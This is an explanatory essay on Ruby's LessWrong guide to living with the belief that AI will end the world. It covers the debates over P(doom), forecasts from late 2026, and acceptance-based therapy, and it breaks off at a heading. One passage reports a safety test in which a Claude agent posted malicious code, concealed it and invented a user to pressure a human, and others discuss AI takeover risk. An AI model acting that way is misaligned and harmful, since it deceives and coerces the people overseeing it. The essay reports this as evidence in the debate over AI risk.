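# Ruby's "A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom": living with the belief that AI will soon end the world

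## What is the guide, and what belief is it written for?

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is an essay about how to live with the belief that artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone within a decade or two. Ruben Bloom, who writes as Ruby, posted it on 6 April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the essay is psychological advice for people who already hold this belief, and Ruby puts the case for the belief in a footnote.

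Ruby belongs to that community. He found the forum in 2012 after searching online for "singularity", became a local organiser in Melbourne, and joined the team that runs LessWrong in 2019 after working as a data scientist and product manager. The team is part of Lightcone Infrastructure, which builds community projects meant to help safeguard humanity's long-term future.

Readers of the essay need to know a few terms. "Doom" means the death of all or nearly all people, and the loss of humanity's future, because of advanced AI. A person's "P(doom)" is the probability they assign to this. Their "timelines" are their estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. The most important estimate here is for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

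### The Quick Guide of 2022

The "slow" in the title refers to an earlier post. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and does research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he treated humanity's survival as very unlikely. Within the same two weeks, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from text. Some people on LessWrong called for pulling "fire alarms", and others decided to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Robert Mushkatblat, now one of Ruby's colleagues, says Yudkowsky's post pushed him to do something about the risk.

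Ruby answered with *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), which gives six pieces of advice:

- Form your own view. Ruby worried that readers would hear respected people sounding alarmed and simply catch the alarm. He wanted them to work through the arguments and decide what they themselves expected to see.
- Work out your own way of living with a high P(doom), so long as it keeps you in touch with reality when reality is uncomfortable.
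- Be gentle with yourself. Coming to terms with the situation might take months.
- Don't take rash action, and be cautious about urging it on others. Even the people with the shortest timelines were counting in years. If the situation called for some bold new plan after the April news, Ruby argued, it had called for one before.
- Be patient about helping. Dire feelings turn easily into urgent ones, but a person with nothing to contribute yet can spend the time getting into a better position.
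- Beware the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step that affects all of them, it only needs one of them to think the step worthwhile, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone and the group tries too many bad ideas. Ruby was thinking of political action, which is often impossible to take back. If nobody had yet tried a plan, the likely reason was that others had thought of it and seen the problems.

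Readers had most trouble with the advice to form their own view. One self-described layperson had followed the forum for years and still could not judge which experts to believe. Another commenter suspected that reading the right blogs could make them equally worried about hyperinflation or animal suffering. A third saw little reason to defer to Yudkowsky over researchers such as Carl Shulman or Paul Christiano, because they thought Yudkowsky had been more confident than his accuracy justified. Ruby had already said in a footnote that there was no consensus. He leaned towards Yudkowsky's view because he knew more of the reasoning behind it and found it compelling.

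Three years later Ruby still stood by all six points but no longer thought they were a full answer. They can keep a newly frightened person from doing something foolish in the first few months, but they help much less with what he calls the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting, year after year, to lose everyone and everything you value.

### A terminal illness that everyone has

Ruby compares believing that AI will soon end the world to having a loved one with a terminal illness. The patient has an uncertain but small number of years left. No known treatment works, and survival would be a surprise, though an experimental cure might turn up, or Ruby might even find one himself with heroic effort. He then extends the diagnosis to himself, everyone he loves or could ever love, everyone they love, and so on. This removes the comfort a dying person usually has of expecting other people, and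 the things they cared about, to carry on.

He also feels that he has lost far more than the second half of a normal lifespan. Ruby is a transhumanist who thinks technology can free people from biological limits, including ageing. He grew up religious and believed in an immortal soul. Soon after losing that belief he began to hope for a radically longer life, so he is not sure he ever strongly expected to die at eighty. He thought that he and the people he loves might live for millennia, and at his wedding in 2015 he gave a speech about dances that never need to end. In the last few years he has felt for the first time that he is going to die. Readers who never shared his hopes will have less to mourn, so some of the essay's heaviness is particular to him.

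Ruby became a parent in 2024. He wants to promise his daughter a flourishing life but can't. "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence," he writes. He quotes a letter to the child in which his wife says she can't promise her a world that will last, but hopes to give her a good childhood in a loving home.

Ruby then asks what to believe, what to pursue, what to pay attention to, and what to feel. He separates attention from belief because a person can be convinced that doom is coming and still avoid ever thinking about it.

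### Why Ruby expects doom

Ruby gives three reasons in the footnote. Alignment may be solvable, but it is hard enough that people who aren't especially trying won't solve it by accident. Almost none of the relevant decision-makers understand the risk well enough or take it seriously. Regulation will eventually fail, because people who never cared much will find the nearest way around any rule that blocks them.

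The conclusion depends mostly on two of these claims, both about human conduct. The claim about alignment is modest, and many people who think doom is far less likely would accept it. The footnote leaves out a step that the conclusion needs, that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Ruby takes that from the wider literature. The essay doesn't argue for it, which is fair because the essay is written for people who already believe it.

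Ruby doesn't commit to a precise probability of doom. In the essay, he wonders whether things might go well by luck: "3% chance? 5%? Not sure." In the comments, he gives a considered P(doom) of "maybe 90-95%" and adds that nine-to-one odds already feel like the thing that is happening. The difference looks small when stated as a probability of doom, but a 10% chance of survival is more than three times a 3% chance.

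### The argument over the number

The essay drew a modest response. Readers' votes gave it 84 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the only reply was a machine-generated summary. A few later LessWrong posts link to it, including "I'll be sad to lose the puzzles" and "You Can't Really Bet on Doom", both from autumn 2025. A list of resources called *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023) puts the 2022 guide first in its section on emotional wellbeing, with the words "Start here". One reader called the new essay their favourite guide to the subject so far, but the longest argument in its comments was about the probability of doom and hardly touched the advice.

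One commenter had first felt doomed about a year earlier, when an illness coincided with a run of AI news, and had panic attacks for months afterwards. They objected to Ruby's remark that the world was doomed only because people were "incapable of not doing something". They thought doom was overdetermined, meaning it had so many causes that changing a few would not have helped. They argued that humans are barely clever enough to build the technology, let alone agree about its dangers, and that governments learn from disasters they survive, which they could not do with extinction. They added that markets reward growth, while no comparable mechanism rewards preventing the end of the world. They suspected that if OpenAI had never existed, the date would have moved by a few years. If doom was overdetermined, they concluded, the future Ruby grieves for "was only ever a mirage".

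Ruby answered that probabilities describe what a person knows. When a coin has landed but you haven't looked at it, 50-50 is still the right estimate. Likewise, humanity could have been doomed all along without anyone yet having good reason to think so. Ruby had been more hopeful because he expected much more time to solve the technical and political problems, until deep learning surprised him. With another fifty years, he would give doom a lower probability. The commenter could not see what fifty years would change, arguing that AI research gets constant feedback from working systems while alignment research gets hardly any.

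Ruby and the commenter disagree about whether time helps. Ruby's position seems easier to defend, because the commenter has to believe that every extra decade would be wasted, and institutions do sometimes change in a decade. The mirage argument also weakens the case for grief less than it seems to. Ruby can say that hope was reasonable on the evidence he had ("justified, but not obvious"), and losing a reasonable hope hurts even if it was never going to come true.

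Others thought all these numbers were too high. One asked what the commenter with the mirage argument knew that other pessimists on the forum didn't, to justify more than 99%. That figure turned out to be the chance of extinction if nobody imposed something as drastic as a global ban on AI research, whereas Ruby's 90–95% took everything into account. Another reader had never understood how anyone could go above 80%, since nothing like this has happened before, no physical law settles it, and even the people who first developed the arguments disagree. Nobody knows when superintelligence will come, how governments will behave, or whether AI might do useful safety research first. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust 95%, but it doesn't show that 80% is the limit, and a person could also use it to distrust 2%.

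In one exchange, a reader objected that P(doom) is subjective, so it must be wrong to live as though you know you are right. Ruby replied that if you think a vial of tasty liquid is 90% likely to be lethal poison, you will act on that. Other people's disagreement might lead you to adjust the figure, but the result is still your own estimate and can still be extreme. On lowering it merely because others disagree, he said he wished he "could have that much faith in people". The response was that keeping such confidence also takes faith in people, namely yourself and those who agree with you. Its writer admired the AI safety community but did not trust its judgement much more than anyone else's.

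The vial example answers the complaint about subjectivity, since people act on personal probabilities all the time. But it is a poor test of whether the probability should be 90%, because nobody would drink from a vial that was 20% likely to be poison either. Refusing the drink means giving up nothing, so people would refuse it across almost the whole disputed range. How to spend the next ten years, however, does depend on whether the probability is 20% or 90%.

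The rejoinder requires giving dissenters very little weight. If someone who puts the chance of doom at 95% averages that with the 20% estimate of equally informed people, giving the dissenters a third of the weight, they come down to 70%. To stay at 90%, they can give the dissenters only about 7%. Ruby could defend so low a weight by saying he has followed the reasoning and most dissenters have not, which is roughly what he said about Yudkowsky in 2022. That defense doesn't work against people like Christiano, who know the arguments as well as anyone.

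### The belief in late 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

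These figures are still some way from Ruby's. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals run the world and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would, and his even odds of takeover assume that nobody slows down. But he is now far closer to the essay's outlook than the commenter would have guessed in 2022, when they named him as a counterweight to Yudkowsky.

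Timelines have shortened as well. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. As late as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected this soonest, gave even odds of it happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will likely happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026)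 that Kokotajlo responded to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger.

Some people who follow the subject closely did not go as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive also doesn't imply that it will kill anyone. Short timelines raise Ruby's P(doom) because he thinks people needed the time, but someone who expects alignment to be easy could read the same forecast calmly.

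Critics dispute both the belief and the probabilities attached to it. After Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) reject the belief itself in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. Like Ruby's guide, their reading list is meant for people made anxious by talk of an AI apocalypse, in this case friends, neighbours and relatives, but their remedy is to stop believing in it. According to a passage they quote from the book *The AI Con*, the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or nonexistent, and doomers and AI enthusiasts both mistakenly believe that autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable.

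The part about power is hard to maintain after METR's findings, or the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano says AI systems produced in about a month. "Nonexistent" also seems too strong. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts a safety test Christiano described in his lecture, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, hid what it had done, and invented a second user to pressure the human in its way. That is some evidence that capable systems will deceive people who obstruct them. It falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone, and Shendruk's complaint applies to every estimate of how likely that is, including Ruby's 95% and Christiano's coin flip.

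## Should someone who expects doom keep thinking about it?

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby advises people who accept his case for doom not to stop thinking about it. His argument starts with truth, which he calls a sacred value and says he will choose over any comforting falsehood, however much it hurts. He wants truth for its own sake, and he also thinks people need it to get the other things they value.

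Ruby has another reason specific to this subject. He thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he can't see how joining them would help. So he won't take comfort in the thought that "there's a chance", or talk himself into plans that make little sense.

Accurate beliefs aren't enough for Ruby, though. He asks whether someone who never thinks about doom is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it, and he regards not thinking about a situation as pretending to be in a different one. He concludes that he shouldn't arrange his life to avoid the thought, though he doesn't try to keep it in mind at every moment either.

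The weakest part of this argument is the step from believing in doom to continuing to think about it. Someone can think hard about doom for a month, change careers because of it, and then hardly think about it for a year. The belief will still have changed what they do. A belief only needs to come to mind when a decision depends on it, which for most people isn't every day. Ruby's best reply is that people who avoid a thought also fail to notice the decisions that depend on it.

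His point about convenient beliefs applies mainly to people who build AI or make rules for it. If a nurse stops thinking about doom, the danger hardly changes. Some of the nurse's decisions still depend on the danger, such as whether to have children or how much to save, but thinking hard about it occasionally would be enough for those.

### How much to look

Ruby calls himself a "Looker", his own word for someone who chooses to look at the doom. He thinks the right share of time to spend looking is somewhere between 0% and 100%, and that nearly everyone is much too close to 0%. He doesn't expect to hit the right amount, so he would rather err by looking too much. He says this may hurt him a little and may be good for the planet.

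It is doubtful that the world benefits when Ruby spends more time thinking about doom. One person can't make up for everyone else's neglect of the subject, and his tenth hour on it in a week probably achieves less than a legislator's first. The extra thinking helps mainly if he acts on it, such as by writing an essay that gets other people to think about the risk.

What a Looker looks at also matters. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay from late 2025, Yudkowsky says that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he sometimes answers, "By remembering that it's not about me." Dwelling on his emotions would mean thinking about something that matters far less to him than the end of the world itself. He doubted that anyone could copy his methods, but Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, had noticed himself veering towards melodrama and found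 the advice useful. Studying how companies test their models and dwelling on one's own dread both feel like facing doom, and Ruby makes room for both, but only the first can teach a person about AI.

### Resting from the thought and avoiding it

Ruby offers two tests for telling rest from avoidance. In the guide, he says that moving your attention away from a feeling is a mistake when it makes you worse at dealing with its cause. In a companion post from the same day, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, he asks whether a person is putting the feelings aside for blocks of time or trying to avoid them all the time.

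A picnic passes both tests. Ruby thinks it could really help to spend an afternoon without feeling that everything must improve the odds of survival. He also approves of gratitude journals, because you can write down what is good in your life without forgetting what is bad.

Ruby counts addictive video games as avoidance, along with drugs. The word "addictive" matters because playing a game for an evening is much like having a picnic. A gaming habit becomes avoidance when it fills every free hour and keeps the player from ever thinking about doom, even if they would still give a high P(doom) when asked.

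A rule never to read AI news is a harder case, and Ruby doesn't discuss it. Someone who works outside the field can act on very few of the daily headlines, so they would lose little by reading one good summary every few months instead. But if they never read any AI news, they would also miss the news that ought to change their plans. One commenter on the guide had followed a similar rule, reading LessWrong for a year but skipping everything about AI because they had a feeling they wouldn't like it. A month after they gave in, they were struggling to find anyone to talk to. They had tried two married friends, but the wife refused to discuss it because it was too stressful. They had considered seeing a therapist but didn't want to pass the dread on. That one conversation with the couple isn't enough to tell, by Ruby's tests, whether the wife was resting or avoiding.

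### Sarah's two worlds

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, argues in "A defence of slowness at the end of the world" for spending most of one's life not thinking about doom. She describes living in two worlds. In the Slow World she has as much time as she ever had, and it's fine to let a day slip by. The Fast World has only a few years left, and she can stand it for minutes or hours before her mind snaps back, like a hand pulled out of ice water. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in the Fast World but not live there. She admits that the Slow World is "ultimately a form of denial".

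Her best reason concerns other people. When a friend gets engaged and imagines decades of marriage, Sarah wants to imagine them too, because that is what being happy for the friend means. When someone dies, she wants to feel the many years she will spend without them. She also fears coming to pity everyone who makes ordinary plans, as if they were swimmers who can't see the tsunami, and she points out that those who pity them could be wrong. Believing that time is short can make people reckless with money, sex and drink. And she likes slow things, such as three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday.

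Ruby assesses her approach differently in his two posts. In a footnote to the guide, he says it violates his principle against distraction and doublethink. In the companion post, he isn't sure it counts as doublethink, and he allows that moving between two modes may be a good way to operate. He says it suits him less, perhaps because he is bad at compartmentalising. He does object to leaving the Fast World in order to care about people properly. He thinks people can learn to relate to others well, and to find meaning in relationships that may not last, while keeping the short future in view.

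Sarah writes of those imagined futures, "I want to delude myself as thoroughly as I can." The footnote fits this statement, which breaks Ruby's rules about both truth and attention. The milder verdict fits what she does, because she keeps the Fast World for work, so her belief still affects her decisions. She also doesn't need the delusion. Guests at the wedding of someone who is seriously ill can be wholeheartedly happy without forgetting the diagnosis. And unless doom is certain, a friend's long marriage remains a real possibility, so she can picture it without believing anything false.

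Sarah's friend Rafael Ruiz, a philosopher working on a doctorate, criticizes her from the other side in *Live like you only have 10 years left*. He calls the Slow World "cope" and thinks people who want to influence the future should live fast as well as work fast. He cares little for pubs or weddings compared with what he calls the Big Things. One commenter argued that if little life is left, the slow pleasures that make it worth living matter even more. Another, writing from experience, said the urgency, the long hours and the sense of a special role in humanity's future closely resemble hypomania, a state of abnormally raised energy and mood. They added that grandiose delusions are hard to tell from sound conclusions when the work seems critical. Ruby wants to keep the urgency while still making room for ordinary pleasures such as weddings.

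### Ordinary life under the bomb

Sarah cites C. S. Lewis in support of her view. In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) told readers frightened of nuclear war to live as they would have when plague came to London almost every year. They would have died someday even if no one had invented the bomb. If it came, they should be "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not huddling together thinking about bombs.

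In the companion post, Ruby likes Lewis's advice to go on living well but makes two objections to the rest. First, Lewis treats the bomb as something that either comes or doesn't, whereas Ruby thinks ordinary people in Western democracies can at least press governments, companies and neighbours about AI. He thinks they should spend quite a lot of their time thinking about it, though not all. Second, he rejects the consolation that everyone was going to die anyway, because each lost year matters to him and he thinks medicine could one day prevent death from old age.

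The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Lewis compares the world to a ship that is certain to sink eventually, and says nobody aboard would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. He also thinks the people most likely to preserve civilisation are those who care more about something else. But he never says what anyone should do about the immediate danger. His answer to the fear of extinction is that the universe will run down anyway. A commenter on the essay replied that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner matters considerably. That reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on Ruby's hopes for medicine.

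The rest of the essay fits neither Sarah's nor Ruby's views very well. Lewis welcomes the bomb as a reminder of what the world is like, because it has woken people "from a pretty dream". He is therefore recommending ordinary life without denial, which puts him nearer to Ruby than to Sarah. But Ruby praises a passage about defying a merciless universe and living by human values, and Lewis sets out that view only to argue that it won't work without something beyond nature.

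A commenter on the guide found a more modest way to live normally. They keep a list of things they care about, with their job first, family second and doom third. The list doesn't include a duty to work out the most important thing and do only that. They call this compartmentalising and say it has helped them every day. The list passes Ruby's tests because, unlike Sarah, they don't have to believe anything false, and doom keeps a fixed place in their life.

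The order makes sense as a ranking of where the person's time does the most good, even though doom would end both the job and the family. A parent can do far more for a child this week than for humanity's odds of survival. Someone who could change those odds would find it harder to justify putting doom third.

### Why certainty can feel easier than doubt

Ruby's rule about truth also means he shouldn't be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. He is tempted to raise his P(doom), because then he would at least know how things stand, and because bad news would hurt less if he had no hope left. He tries to resist by reviewing what he knows and continuing to pay attention to the world, although this feels harder than concluding that doom is certain.

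Ruby explains the pull by "ambiguity aversion", which he describes as preferring a certain bad outcome to an uncertain but less bad one. Researchers use the term differently, to mean a preference for known odds over unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, people would rather bet on an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls than on one where the mix is unknown, whichever colour wins, though both bets are uncertain. Ruby describes something closer to risk aversion, but people choosing between a sure loss of money and a gamble on a larger one often take the gamble. Ambiguity aversion may well play some part, since nobody knows the odds of doom. But it concerns which bets people choose, and Ruby is worried about what he will let himself believe.

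An experiment on stress fits his experience better. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) gave 45 volunteers 320 trials each. In each trial, the volunteers saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was underneath. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand. The odds shifted every 26 to 38 trials between 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50, and the volunteers had to work them out as they went. They rated their stress 65 times, and the researchers also measured sweating and, in 22 people, pupil size.

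People tended to feel more stressed the less predictable they believed the next outcome to be. If p is the believed chance of a shock, this uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50% and falls to 0.09 at 90%. So even odds tended to be more stressful than a very likely shock. Pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. But this explanation was the best fit for only an estimated 41% of the volunteers.

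That gives some support to Ruby's remark that certainty feels easier. But de Berker and colleagues separately measured uncertainty about the odds themselves, which predicted stress less well, so the result doesn't support his appeal to ambiguity. They also don't claim that lasting stress works the same way. A shock is over in a moment, and a person who is sure of getting one still expects to go home afterwards. If the formula applied to doom, someone who put the probability at 2% would be as calm as someone who put it at 98%, which is hard to believe.

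They also found that the volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely guessed better, with a correlation of 0.37 for the stress ratings and 0.62 for the pupil measurements. This is encouraging for anyone trying to stay calibrated, because the discomfort of not knowing may go along with learning. But we can't tell from a correlation whether the discomfort helps.

### Thinking again in 2028

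It is hard to stay calibrated if your feelings determine which evidence you consider. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspects that this happens to many people who worry about AI. He joined the same community in 2011, and in June 2025 he proposed that people stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 came and the situation still felt basically the same.

Valentine compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops, though he doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. His parents had lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later through fears about the millennium computer bug and the Mayan calendar. He guesses that some people carry a very early hurt that they can only express by describing the world as horrifying, and that they then confirm one another's horror. He admits he may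 be wrong about this, and that anyone without such a hurt would have trouble proving it. He also wants the community to describe a future worth aiming at, because he thinks "Don't look here" is much harder to follow than "Look here instead".

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that 2028 was far too early. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict only about a fifth of the recorded predictions. Another commenter pointed out that a delay wouldn't show much about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. A third commenter thought the proposal was backwards, since people should take it easier now and work hardest as the end gets near. Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting, but he still wanted to know what they could observe by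 2028 that would distinguish real danger from a shared emotional habit.

The date also looks unsuitable now because the condition for pausing will probably never be met. Late 2026 already feels very different from June 2025, and forecasters have shortened their timelines. The forecasts also haven't behaved much like a Shepard tone. In the same thread, an "AI 2027" author said their timelines had lengthened by about a year, which had been "really nice, psychologically".

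People don't need to wait until 2028 to ask Valentine's question about motives. One commenter suggested comparing how much attention a subject gets with how much it matters for reducing the risk. They argued that predictions of when advanced AI will arrive are gripping but less useful than their popularity suggests, while research into how models work internally is useful but stirs little emotion. They guessed that most people involved were letting emotion guide their attention. A Looker could make the same comparison for a week of their own reading.

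## What should one do with the painful feelings?

People who follow Ruby's advice to keep looking at doom will often feel terrible, and he thinks this is why most people don't look. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he blames both false beliefs and avoidance on the wish to escape unpleasant feelings. He calls it a major flaw of the human mind that people in a bad situation so often change their thinking instead of the situation. Anyone who wants to keep looking therefore has to get better at bearing painful feelings.

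Ruby's advice starts from a few beliefs about emotions. He thinks people can tolerate almost all of them, though strong ones can be distracting and very inconvenient. People can also feel several at once, so someone who dreads the future can still enjoy a meal. He also thinks emotions exist to guide action, as thoughts do, but can guide it badly.

Ruby's example is a stolen lunch. Your food has vanished from the office fridge for the third time, and you are furious with a colleague. You may have the wrong person. Or you may be right, but the colleague is 80 and has dementia, so anger will achieve nothing and it would be better to help them retire. Ruby warns especially against treating the strength of a feeling as evidence: "I feel so angry so he must have done it!!" Likewise, neither a night of terror after reading a forecast nor a calm week is a reason to change your P(doom).

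### Acceptance and Struggling

Ruby distinguishes Struggling from Acceptance, capitalizing both words to mark his own use of them. Struggling means meeting an unpleasant emotion with resistance or an urgent wish to escape it. Acceptance means letting the emotion be present without having to get rid of it. You don't have to like the emotion, and you may still try to change it, but only by making your beliefs truer or improving reality, which he calls legitimate means. He considers it illegitimate to deceive yourself or to shift your attention in ways that make you worse at dealing with the cause.

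He also recommends learning to leave a gap between feeling an emotion and responding to it. In that gap you can ask whether what you are about to do will help.

In an invented example, a mother is having dinner with her five-year-old, who says he will be a ship's captain when he grows up. She thinks he may never grow up, and dread hits her. If she Struggles, she decides she can't possibly feel this now. She tells herself the forecasters are probably wrong, though she believed them an hour ago, and picks up her phone to look for good news. Her son asks for water twice before she hears him. She finds no good news, and now she feels guilty as well.

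If she Accepts the dread, she notices it and her urge to reach for the phone. She pauses and asks herself whether picking it up would help her son or improve anyone's chances of survival. It wouldn't, so she leaves it where it is and asks him what kind of ship. The dread is still there, and dinner is a little worse for it. If the dread has reminded her of something worth doing, such as writing to her member of parliament, she can do that after he is asleep.

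Ruby says that when he stops fighting these feelings, they are much more likely to fade into the background for a while. In his companion post, he acknowledges that a person who Accepts a feeling in order to make it go away is technically still Struggling, but he finds that this sometimes works anyway. He recommends a little mindfulness practice to learn the skill, although he has never meditated for much longer than an hour. One of the two guides he suggests is about pain relief, because he thinks of lasting grief for the world as a kind of chronic pain.

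Ruby's division into legitimate and illegitimate means of relief doesn't properly account for medicine. He mentions drugs only as a way of shifting attention. Someone who takes medication for panic attacks hasn't corrected a belief or improved the world, so their relief isn't legitimate according to his list. But the medication may leave them much better able to deal with the cause, and by that more basic standard the relief should count as legitimate.

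### What it means to be "not okay"

Many people who write about doom ask how to be okay. Ruby finds it easier to describe not being okay, which he breaks down into thoughts like these:

- If I stay in this state, it will destroy me.
- I can't function like this, because it is too upsetting.
- I have to deal with this before I do anything else.
- I am deeply disoriented.
- I can't carry on as before. I have to stop and work out a new way to live, and I don't know how to relate to what is happening.

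Ruby thinks his approach offers a solution to all of these problems. Acceptance helps most with the thoughts that one can't function with the feeling and that one has to deal with it first. A parent who has got through dinner while feeling dread has some evidence that they can function and that the dread can wait. Acceptance helps less when a person feels disoriented, and there Ruby relies on the other half of his advice, committing to keep pursuing what one values.

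Ruby tells readers that almost no emotion will destroy them. That is true of ordinary distress, but he adds in a footnote that someone in severe distress is not okay if they are at risk of grievously harming themselves, and he compares them to a person with an untreated stab wound. Making room for the feeling isn't enough for someone at that risk, who needs a doctor or a crisis line the same day, whatever they believe about AI.

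### What Ruby takes from therapy

Ruby calls his method his own take on existing approaches, and says he never found a resource that explains it the way he uses it. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to make room for painful thoughts and feelings while acting on their values, and his advice has the same two steps. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide, combines acceptance with learning how to change. It includes the skill of radical acceptance, which means fully acknowledging the facts of a situation, however painful.

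Ruby says that he accepts only his emotional experience, and that "reality sucks, let's change it". This differs less from Linehan's view than it may seem, because she doesn't ask anyone to approve of the facts or to stop trying to change them, and Ruby also insists on acknowledging them, under the heading of truth.

Ruby differs more from ACT. Its therapists teach "defusion", which means noticing a thought as a thought without getting drawn into whether it is correct. Ruby wants to know whether it is correct, because he thinks correcting a belief is one of the proper ways to change a feeling. Checking makes sense for a belief that might change your career. But an anxious person can reconsider many times a day whether everyone will die, and defusion would help them more than reviewing the evidence again.

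### What the trials found

Ruby used an AI research tool to look for mainstream advice on grief and found little that was new to him. Trials of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) in people with cancer are more useful here, because these patients' fears are often realistic. According to *The role of psychological flexibility in relation to health outcomes* (2025), ACT suits them because it doesn't assume that great distress is abnormal. The paper cites a meta-analysis that pooled eight studies of 488 people with advanced cancer. ACT reduced anxiety, depression, distress and fatigue and improved quality of life, but had no significant effect on pain. In *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (2024), Jiang, Sun and colleagues pooled 16 randomised trials with 711 patients, an average of about 44 per trial, and also concluded that ACT helps.

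It is harder to say how much acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) helps. The meta-analysis *The effect of acceptance and commitment therapy on negative emotions* (2026) covers a different illness, stroke. In 15 studies with about 1,300 patients, ACT reduced depression by 1.37 standard deviations compared with conventional care (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.86). If scores follow a bell curve, the average ACT patient ended up less depressed than about 91% of the comparison group.

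That is far more than talking therapies usually achieve, and there are reasons to distrust it. The studies' results varied widely, and 94% of that variation reflects something other than chance. The benefit was 1.58 standard deviations when patients rated themselves and 0.97 when clinicians rated them, though that difference could be due to chance. *The Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Transitional-Age Youth* (Keulen, Deković and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate effect across 65 studies of people aged 15 to 25, which may be a more believable guide to what ACT does in general.

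Some of this should carry over to fear of AI. An ACT therapist doesn't have to persuade a patient that the danger is unreal, so they can help someone who expects doom without first settling whether that person is right. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026) makes a similar case for using ACT in life-threatening illness, where some suffering is unavoidable. But unlike someone who expects doom, a cancer patient has a diagnosis that doctors can confirm and usually expects their family to outlive them. The trials also tested courses of treatment, which are much more intensive than reading an essay.

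Distress about climate change is a closer parallel, since it also concerns a shared danger that one person can hardly affect. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (2024) calls such anxiety a potentially rational response that can motivate people to act, but notes that researchers have linked it to depression, insomnia and trouble functioning. Research on what helps is at an early stage. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (2025) describes a planned trial with only 50 participants, intended partly to test whether a larger trial is feasible.

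Ruby also thinks that desperation to escape a feeling makes people less effective, so those who Accept it should do more good. *From eco-affective narrowing to agency* (2026) proposes testing a similar idea directly, by randomly assigning people with high climate anxiety to an acceptance-based programme and measuring whether they become readier to act. The trials so far support Acceptance as a way to suffer less, but the claim about effectiveness rests mainly on Ruby's experience.

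### Depression

Ruby suspects that depression is sometimes useful. To him, it often seems to come from feeling stuck, as though the brain had withdrawn motivation from a plan that wasn't going to work. He therefore thinks that some depression, or even a lot, is normal and perhaps good while confronting doom. He advises readers to allow the feeling but keep sleeping and eating well, see people, and find moments of joy where they can. But he warns that people can stay depressed too long and miss much of the good still available. He wishes he knew more about what separates healthy from unhealthy depression.

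He also tells depressed readers to distrust their forecasts. Expecting doom can make people depressed, and he thinks depression makes every prediction gloomier. This bias is hard to correct for while depressed. A person could write down their P(doom) and their reasons when they feel well, then check during a bad month whether they have learned anything new or only feel worse.

Ruby's advice on sleep and company is sound, but he is too relaxed about the rest. His idea about what depression is for is, as he says, a guess. A reader with a serious depressive illness could easily take "that's fine, feel that way!" as a reason to wait, and Ruby never tells them to see a doctor. When low mood or loss of interest lasts most of the day for two weeks, clinicians consider a diagnosis, and treatment can help even if the person is right about AI.

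### When looking becomes a compulsion

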